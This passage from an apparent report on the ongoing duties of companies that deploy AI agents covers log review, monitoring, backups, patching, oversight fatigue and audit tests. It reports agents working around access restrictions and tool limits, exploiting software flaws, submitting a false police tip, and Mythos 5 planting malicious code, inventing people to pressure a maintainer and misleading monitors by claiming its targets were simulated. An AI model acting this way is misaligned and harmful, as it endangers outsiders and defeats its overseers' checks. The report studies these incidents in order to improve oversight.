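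The framework's main gap is recovery. It treats reversibility as something to assess before choosing a task, but a company can also make an agent's actions reversible by keeping good backups. The recommendations on limits and controls do not include storing backups beyond the agent's reach or practising restoring them. IMDA may have considered this too basic to mention, but PocketOS had not done it.

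### Stricter advice from cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It is more cautious than the framework from Singapore's IMDA, which leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can accept.

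The agencies also say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A human should approve the deletion of important records and any request to delete logs. Agents should have no write access to the logs, so that a faulty or hijacked agent can't remove the evidence. Credentials should expire as soon as a job is finished.

The agencies want companies to test how they would contain and recover from a compromised agent. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, an Australian government document, calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. These measures are closer to a duty to test backups, although the agencies' guidance does not specify where to keep the copies.

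Rollback does not always work when an agent's action affects someone else. In August 2026, the Australian agency repeated its advice after an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

Many companies will ignore advice to keep agents to low-risk work, because programming is one of the most popular uses of agents. But programming can be fairly low-risk if the agent works on a copy, has no live credentials and can't install its own changes. A deployer can check for live access by trying to reach the live database from the agent's environment, using only what the agent could find there. If the connection succeeds, the agent could make it too. The company should repeat the test whenever it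 adds a tool or changes a role, since Amazon discovered its engineer's excess permissions only after the outage.

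## Agent actions on real websites that were discovered late

When an agent does something wrong on someone else's website, the company running it may not find out for months, because the company's own systems keep working. By comparison, a company usually finds out within minutes if its agent deletes the company's database. The best-documented cases of late discovery come from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models. Both were running the agents themselves, and both later searched their logs for similar cases.

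Anthropic is best known as a provider, but it is also a deployer, because it runs its own Claude models in tests and in its daily work.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the actions into four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
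- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around the limits of the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

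Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a broken link, but an agent may respond the same way to an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose, where persistence is harmful.

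Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". That judgement may be right, but its reliability depends on how well the company had searched. A September assessment by Anthropic shows how hard such a search can be. It covers four more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

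Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of a model's actions and written reasoning. It found three incidents and published them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed in the logs for about seven months.

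Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders.

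Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude submitted it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. If both reports are correct, Anthropic took at least 62 days to discover the tip and then fewer than 20 to notify the police.

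The police had not known about the tip either. They searched the website's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached a detective. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and told the companies to take all necessary steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were also angry that nobody had told them for months.

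The tip did no known harm, but Anthropic can take little credit for that. If the site had not treated the message as spam, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead or raised a family's hopes. The police had a copy of the message all along but could not have known that software wrote it. If Anthropic's agents had been required to identify themselves and their operator on every form they submitted, the police could have contacted the company in July.

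Anthropic could also have foreseen that an agent performing tasks on random web pages would eventually reach a form that goes to a real person. It could have let Claude fill in forms while software blocked the final submission, just as a company can let a coding agent propose a deletion but not carry it out.

### The UK institute's cybersecurity test

A week after the Philadelphia tip, AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise that required agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI was the deployer, and the providers included Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. Both choices were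 common practice among evaluators.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers.

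These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents' actions during the test.

Even a few days' delay in discovery let one agent's actions affect later agents. The agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A deployer that reviews sessions one at a time, weeks later, could easily miss the connection.

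AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But AISI noted that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise legitimately.

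It therefore investigated the model as well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

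Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer models have behaved better in similar tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Assuming that training is the reason would be risky for a deployer. AISI (2026) takes the same view in its follow-up, arguing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

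AISI emphasised that the public cannot buy these models in the configuration it tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its generally available counterpart. Those organisations have more reason than most deployers to monitor their agents closely.

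### Recording an action, reading the record and telling people

All these actions left a record. The delays arose because nobody read the record, or because nobody passed on what it contained.

| Case | When it happened | When the deployer noticed | When the affected people heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during an Anthropic test | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
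| AISI's cybersecurity test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August, for GitHub, which hosts the software project |

Other industries have had the same failures. Knight Capital's staff left warning emails unread, and Cruise's staff did not tell the regulator that one of their cars had dragged a pedestrian, even though their cameras had recorded it.

If nobody reads the logs, a deployer needs staff or software to review them by a set deadline. If staff know about an incident but tell no one, the deployer needs a named person with the authority to contact outsiders without waiting for a full investigation. While its own investigation was still going on, AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted.

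The law does little to speed this up yet. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents immediately does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a single false tip might not count as serious. Anthropic and AISI deserve credit for publishing their cases voluntarily. Other deployers may have similar cases that they have not found or have chosen not to disclose.

### How much a random sample would catch

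A deployer with thousands of sessions a day cannot have people read them all. The simplest alternative is to read a random sample. If reviewers read a fraction *q* of sessions, each bad session has a chance of 1 − *q* of escaping them. If there are *k* bad sessions, the chance that reviewers see at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Sessions that contain the problem | Chance of seeing at least one if staff read 1% | Chance if staff read 10% |
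|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise the problem when they see it, so real results would be worse.

Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions a month and each takes six minutes to read. Reading a 1% sample takes 100 hours a month, which one person can manage. Reading a 10% sample takes 1,000 hours, which requires about six full-time staff. If the same problem occurs in 20 sessions every month, someone reading the 1% sample will take between five and six months on average to find it.

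Sampling is therefore good at finding an agent's common behavior but very poor at finding rare events. A refund agent that regularly approves slightly too much money will show up quickly, but a single false message to the police has a 1% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, and reading ten times as much raises that only to 10%.

### What automated screening adds and what it misses

Software can check every session and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If it detects 80% of bad sessions, it has an 80% chance of catching one when only one exists, compared with 1% for the sample. It also makes very large searches possible. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan picked out would have taken about 150 people a year, at two minutes per transcript. According to iTnews, AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for behaviour it might have missed.

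False alarms limit the benefit. If the software also flags 1% of harmless sessions, the company with 100,000 sessions a month gets about 1,000 false alarms. If 20 of those sessions are bad, reviewers would find 16 real problems among more than 1,000 flagged sessions. They could soon start dismissing alerts out of habit, as people who approve a coding agent's commands do.

A more serious weakness is that screening errors are not random. The software may miss all 20 bad sessions if they share a feature it cannot recognise, even though an 80% detection rate would make this almost impossible with random errors. Anthropic's searches suggest several ways this can happen.

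A search may miss an incident because it leaves out the relevant logs, as Anthropic's first one did, or because it targets a different kind of incident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents comparable to a break-in and apparently missed the Philadelphia tip, which it reportedly found only after publishing the results. Signs of internet access would not have made that session stand out much, because Claude was supposed to be using the web.

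An agent's own explanations can also mislead monitoring software. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most worrying of the company's own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. An agent's explanations can mislead people as well. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said.

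One remedy is for the software to ignore the agent's explanations and list every session in which it submitted a form, opened an account or sent a message to an outsider. If that happened in 500 of the 100,000 sessions, staff could read all 500 in 50 hours, half the time the 1% sample takes. The list would have included the session with the Philadelphia tip, whatever Claude wrote about it. The method works less well for an agent whose job is to send messages, because almost every session would be listed.

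Deployers should also keep reading a small random sample of the sessions that the software did not flag. Of these checks, only this one can reveal a kind of problem nobody thought to look for. However, a clean sample gives weak reassurance. If staff read 1,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% are bad, which could still mean 300 bad sessions a month if there are 100,000 unflagged sessions.

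### Blocking actions before they happen

Log review, however careful, finds an action only after it has affected someone, so Anthropic has also added real-time controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would suit incidents like the break-ins, but it might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Claude had neither escaped nor gained unintended access.

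In October the company went further and cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access is the most reliable of these measures, because an agent cannot send a false tip to a police website it cannot reach, but it also makes tests less realistic. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

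As a compromise, AISI will allow internet access only where someone has actively justified it, with finer controls on what an agent can reach and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Most companies will need something similar, because an agent that books travel or orders supplies can't do its job without the web. Anthropic has the same problem outside its tests. Its October report also covered internal use of Claude, but the suspension applies only to evaluations.

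## Which continuing duties reduce harm

Duties that sound sensible, such as reading logs, testing backups and reviewing an agent's commands, may not reduce harm. The only large experiment on car inspections, for example, found no fall in accidents. Most of the evidence for companies that run agents comes by analogy from other fields, where researchers have studied continuing duties much longer. The direct evidence is recent, and most of it concerns how well people, software or other agents catch an agent's mistakes.

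### The Norwegian inspection experiment

In 1986 Norwegian researchers randomly divided about 204,000 cars into three groups. Inspectors examined about 46,000 cars every year for three years, examined another 46,000 once, and did not examine the other 112,000 or so. Stein Fosser, who published the results in 1992, compared the groups over four years and found that the inspected cars were in better condition but that accident rates did not differ significantly. The groups were large enough to reveal any difference above 3%, according to wheelchair.ch's *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*.

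Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*, searched more than 5,000 references for studies that compared individual vehicles or drivers. Only six met their criteria, and Fosser's was the only experiment. They note that Norwegian officials were also stopping up to 20% of vehicles a year for random roadside checks. Owners in the uninspected group therefore still had a reason to repair their brakes, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding scheduled inspections to those checks.

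The other five studies are weaker and disagree. In Alabama, cars whose owners chose to have them inspected had 9% fewer crashes, but careful owners may be more likely to volunteer. Another study found that cars inspected every six months had 8% fewer crashes than cars inspected yearly, after adjusting for age. A later Norwegian study found that inspections reduced defects and that cars with defects crashed more, yet crash rates rose after inspections. Drivers may take more risks in a car they believe is safe. People who neglect their cars may also crash more mainly because they drive badly, which repairs would not change.

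Fosser's result makes a large benefit from inspections unlikely for ordinary cars in a country with roadside checks, but a small one is quite possible. Estimates of the share of crashes that vehicle defects help to cause range from 3% to 19% in developed countries. In a rough calculation where inspections prevent half of those crashes, accidents fall by 2.5% if the true share is 5%, and by 9.5% if it is 19%. The experiment could easily have missed the smaller drop but should have detected the larger one.

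Regular inspection may benefit driverless vehicles more than human-driven ones. A human driver can feel that the brakes are soft and slow down, while a driverless shuttle depends on its sensors for every decision and may have nobody on board to notice that one has come loose. The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 shows that skipped maintenance can kill when a machine has no backup for a worn part. But nobody has compared inspection intervals for driverless vehicles or run a similar experiment on keeping an agent's policy pages up to date.

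### Electronic logs for lorry drivers

US law limits lorry drivers' driving time and requires them to take 10 hours off between shifts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Many drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. On 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all drivers to record their hours with electronic devices that are hard to manipulate. It had predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

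*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested that prediction. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of those companies as a control group for changes at smaller ones.

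After the mandate, companies with a single lorry committed 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

This is probably because most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Once they could no longer hide extra hours, some drove faster during the hours they had. The device recorded working time, so it discouraged hours violations but not speeding, which may be more dangerous.

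The control group is imperfect, because a company with thousands of lorries may respond differently to a busy year than a driver who owns one, though the researchers did adjust for the amount of freight. In a separate study, Elking (2022) examined road deaths and also found that the mandate had not reduced them. Since the two studies had similar results, the mandate probably did not produce the predicted benefit, at least in the first months.

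A deployer of agents could repeat this mistake with its own staff. If a retailer logs only whether clerks review every large refund within an hour, clerks who rush the reviews will still have perfect compliance records.

The lorry studies are much less relevant to logs that people use to investigate incidents. Anthropic found the old break-in in its transcripts, which is direct evidence that such logs can reveal an agent's misconduct, even if late.

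### Patching deadlines

Updates can correct known faults. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began listing software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Its order *BOD 22-01* required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually within two or three weeks.

The number of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies but by only 31% at local governments and infrastructure operators, according to SecurityWeek. The order did not bind the local governments and operators, though they could read the same list. This suggests that the binding deadline got flaws fixed faster than publishing the list alone would have. But federal agencies also had more help from CISA, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap.

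The Record reported that agencies also fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. That comparison is less convincing, since even without an order, a competent security team would hurry to fix a flaw that attackers are using. The security company Bitsight found that organisations outside government fixed listed flaws 3.5 times faster than others, but The Record gives their median time as 174 days.

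All these figures measure how quickly organisations patch. Nobody seems to have shown how many break-ins the deadlines prevented, and ThreatDown, a security company's blog, acknowledges that such figures are hard to find. Recent trends are discouraging. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, cited in Heaton's (2026) *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws and that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days. Google's figures, cited in VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*, suggest that attackers now start exploiting a flaw on average a week before its patch exists, when a patching deadline cannot stop them.

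CISA replaced the order in June 2026, partly because hackers use AI. Agencies now have three days to deal with the most serious flaws (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). They can repair the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new system in full, so it is too early to measure the results.

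### Updates that break a working system

Faster updating also carries a risk. Knight Capital's fatal error was made in an update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind, but their computers crashed too because that setting did not cover this type of file.

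When a provider replaces the model behind a company's agent, both switching and staying carry risks. The new version may break something that worked, but the old one may have a dangerous weakness that the new one corrects, such as being too easy to persuade. The company can stay with the old version only temporarily, because providers eventually retire old models.

The retailer from the first example could replay old refund requests through the new model before switching. Suppose the old model got 1% of cases wrong and the new one gets 3% wrong. If the retailer replays 200 cases and rejects any model that makes more than four mistakes, it will catch the worse model about 72% of the time. It will also reject a model as accurate as the old one about 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases and a suitable threshold, it would almost always tell the two apart. A few hundred cases are therefore enough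 to reveal a much worse model, but would often miss a smaller change or a rare, serious mistake.

The retailer should run the test with the same tools, permissions and instructions that the agent will have when deployed. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent's results should be attributed to its whole configuration, because the software around a model can change what the agent does even if the model stays the same. A provider's own test scores are therefore a poor substitute for this test.

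Under CISA's order, an agency that cannot patch a system within three days can disconnect it. Deployers of AI agents could take a similar approach to act quickly without skipping the test. If a provider announces a serious weakness in its current model, a retailer can stop its agent from paying refunds that afternoon and spend the following week testing the replacement model.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

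On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to monitor the road and take over if necessary, was watching a television programme on her phone. The car detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

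The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one.

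Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them. The person monitoring the car could also have prevented the death but, unlike the automatic brake, could lose attention through boredom.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators in real time. These were sensible changes, but one accident cannot show how many crashes they would prevent. It is better evidence that deployers need to check whether a supervisor is still paying attention, not just put one on duty. Prosecutors, however, charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no charges against Uber. This outcome fits what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited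 control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) believe that people who oversee agents gradually lose the skill and attention the job requires, a problem they consider deeper than boredom. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine finally fails.

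They add that providers often train or evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The paper is a review and an argument rather than an experiment, and it relies partly on developers' own accounts and on research into other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. Anthropic's test with planted commands directly supports the claim about short-term fatigue, since participants blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. Long-term loss of skill among people who supervise agents is plausible, but nobody has measured it nearly as well, and the effect on training is a hypothesis.

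Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They also suggest limiting shift length, rotating staff between tasks, having reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. Breaks and rotations are especially useful because they still work when a reviewer is too tired to notice it. However, nobody has shown how much any of these measures reduces harm from agents, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

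In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving most of the human work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save. She would instead set rules in advance, such as never revealing unpublished results and always passing on messages from journalists. The agent would stop and ask only in cases she had specified, and she would later read the logs and correct the rules. The paper offers a philosophical argument and no trial, but the argument fits the evidence that people review badly when they have to review everything. The approach is weak against harmful actions that no rule anticipated, because she could correct the rules only after the first one had happened.

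### Teams of agents with a safety lead

Companies increasingly let several agents divide a job among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model, and provides the most direct experimental evidence on how the way a deployer organises agents affects safety.

In one task, the researchers gave the agents two goals that could not both be met, to see which one they would sacrifice. The agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet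 the 95% target. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

Each team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that split the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

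The main reason seems to be that no agent treated the safety of the whole system as its job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and those that noticed missed cases more often ignored them or left them to others. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the gap. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation.

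The researchers then tried ways of closing the gap. Having the agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and name one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15, but neither worked consistently across models. On the news task, even the combination closed only part of the gap for one model.

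Airlines have to name a director of safety for a similar reason. But the safety lead in this experiment was an AI agent, so the result does not show that naming a human manager would have the same effect. All the agents were Claude models working on small, artificial tasks. "Safer" also has a narrow meaning here, because software that treated every patient would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 each. The teams with a safety lead moved back towards the balance that a single agent chose, which may not be the balance a hospital wants.

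The results also strengthen the case for testing after a model changes. A company that replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos Preview could have tested one agent, found nothing wrong, and then deployed a team of agents that missed far more patients. Testing on one task would not have been enough either, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

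### Reporting incidents and stopping systems

The effect of incident reporting on harm has rarely been measured well, partly because the number of reports is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a robotaxi company has 100 near misses a year and reports 20% of them. It then improves both its cars and its reporting, and the next year it has 75 near misses and reports 40%. Its reports rise from 20 to 30 although its cars are safer. The case for reporting rests mainly on individual investigations, such as those that led to new rules for jackscrews after the Alaska Airlines crash.

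The evidence is much stronger for automatic stops than for manual ones. One agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it manually. Automatic limits caught most of Citigroup's mistaken order, while Knight Capital, which lacked them, nearly went bankrupt. For agents, the best evidence is Anthropic's test of its own product, in which a second model blocked far more of the planted commands than human reviewers did.

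### The duties compared

In the table, "direct" means the evidence comes from AI agents, and "analogy" means it comes from another field. The cost judgements are rough.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | How fast it acts | Strength of evidence | Cost | How far it carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Worn parts and outdated documents | Weeks or months | Analogy: one large experiment found no fall in accidents, and weaker studies disagree | Moderate | Poorly, since software does not wear out, though the documents it reads go out of date |
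| Human supervision | Mistakes that an alert person would notice | Seconds to minutes | Direct: reviewers missed most planted commands. Analogy: the Tempe investigation | High | Well, since people also stop paying attention to agents |
| Safety lead and written requirements for a team of agents | Problems that no agent treats as its own | During the task | Direct: good experiments, but on small tasks and one company's models | Probably low | Already about agents, but untested in real use |
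| Updating | Known flaws | Days or weeks | Analogy: deadlines probably speed up patching, with unknown effects on attacks | Moderate, plus the risk of breaking something | Partly, since a new model changes much more than a patch does |
| Logging | Hidden violations and unexplained accidents | Only once someone reads the log | Analogy: better compliance without fewer crashes. Direct: a few cases of late discovery | Low to store, high to read | Well for investigations, less well for prevention |
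| Incident reporting | The same accident happening elsewhere | Months or years | Analogy: individual investigations | Low | Unclear |
| Automatic stopping | Fast mistakes that software can recognise | Under a second to a few seconds | Direct: a provider's test of its own product. Analogy: trading losses | Low to moderate, plus some blocked legitimate actions | Well for payments and deletions, poorly for misleading messages |

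The duties with the best direct evidence are carried out before or during an agent's work, perhaps partly because these are easier to study. Researchers can plant a dangerous command and see the result the same day, while the benefit of an incident report may come years later at a different company.

### Duties with no measured effect

Inspections and logs may still be useful despite the results for Norwegian cars and American lorries, because a duty can deter people who are never checked. The Norwegian experiment could not measure this effect, since owners in all three groups knew that an official might stop them at the roadside. The lorry data do show deterrence. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier article by the same three researchers, reports that among independent drivers, 10.6% of inspections found an intentional hours violation before the mandate, 8% during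 a few months of light enforcement, and 6% once officials enforced the rule strictly. The researchers suspect that the rate fell no further because roadside inspections are so rare.

A duty can also help people learn from failures. Nobody would have known about Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police if Anthropic had kept no record of it. Such a record may lead to a safer design two years later, but a comparison of this year's accidents would not measure that benefit.

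A regulator could also use these defences to excuse any pointless paperwork. They are more persuasive when they lead to a testable prediction. If a duty works by deterrence, violations should rise when checks become rarer. If it works through learning, somebody should be able to name a change that resulted from the records. Germany's rule that keepers must delete inspection reports after six months does badly on the second test.

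Regulators could learn more by randomly choosing which deployers become subject to a duty first. A trial that counted incidents would have to be very large, though. Suppose a duty prevents 20% of incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect, the group without the duty would need about 350 incidents. If each deployer averages one incident every ten years, the trial would need about 3,500 deployers in each group for a year.

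Planting errors would give an answer much sooner. To test whether regular breaks double the share of dangerous commands that its reviewers catch, from 14% to 28%, a company would need about 130 planted commands with breaks and 130 without, spread over many reviewers. The test would still measure detection rather than harm, much as the patching figures measure speed, but a reviewer who approves a planted deletion would probably have approved a real one.

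## How outsiders can verify that a deployer complies

Outsiders usually see only what a deployer shows them, but some duties are still easy to check. For example, an inspector can order the deployer to stop its system and then watch what happens. Supervision is much harder to check, because a clerk who reads every request and a clerk who approves them out of habit can leave almost identical records.

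### A test for each duty

| Duty | Easy to see | Hard to see | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Signed inspection reports | Whether the mechanic did the work properly | Re-inspect a few randomly chosen vehicles within days of their last inspection |
| Supervision staffing | The rota and training certificates | Attention, competence and authority | Plant errors and count how many the supervisors catch |
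| Updating | The version now in use | Whether anyone tested it first | Ask for the test results from before the switch and rerun some of the cases |
| Logging | The existence of a log | Whether the log is complete | Make requests as ordinary customers and look for each one in the log |
| Incident reporting | The reports that arrived | Incidents that nobody reported | Compare the reports with complaints, insurance claims and emergency calls |
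| Stopping | The existence of a stop function | Whether the person on duty can use it in time | Order a stop without warning, time it, and look for actions that still go through |

A stop drill is most informative outside normal working hours. An inspector could request a refund from a retailer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, wait until the payment is in the queue, and then tell the staff on duty to halt the agent. If the money still arrives, the stop function did not cancel pending actions, even if it halted new work. At a robotaxi company, the inspector should stop only one car, in a safe place, because stopping a whole fleet in traffic would be dangerous.

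The logging test needs few requests. If a deployer's log misses 5% of events at random, 50 test requests have a 92% chance of revealing at least one gap. The test works only if the deployer cannot tell the inspector's requests from other customers' requests.

The outsider should write the planted errors and choose the shift, because a deployer that plants its own could pick obvious ones and put its best clerks on duty. Software later in the process must block any planted refund that a clerk approves. A handful of planted errors is too few to judge a team. If clerks catch nine out of ten, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 78% to 97%.

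### Chained hashes and outside timestamps

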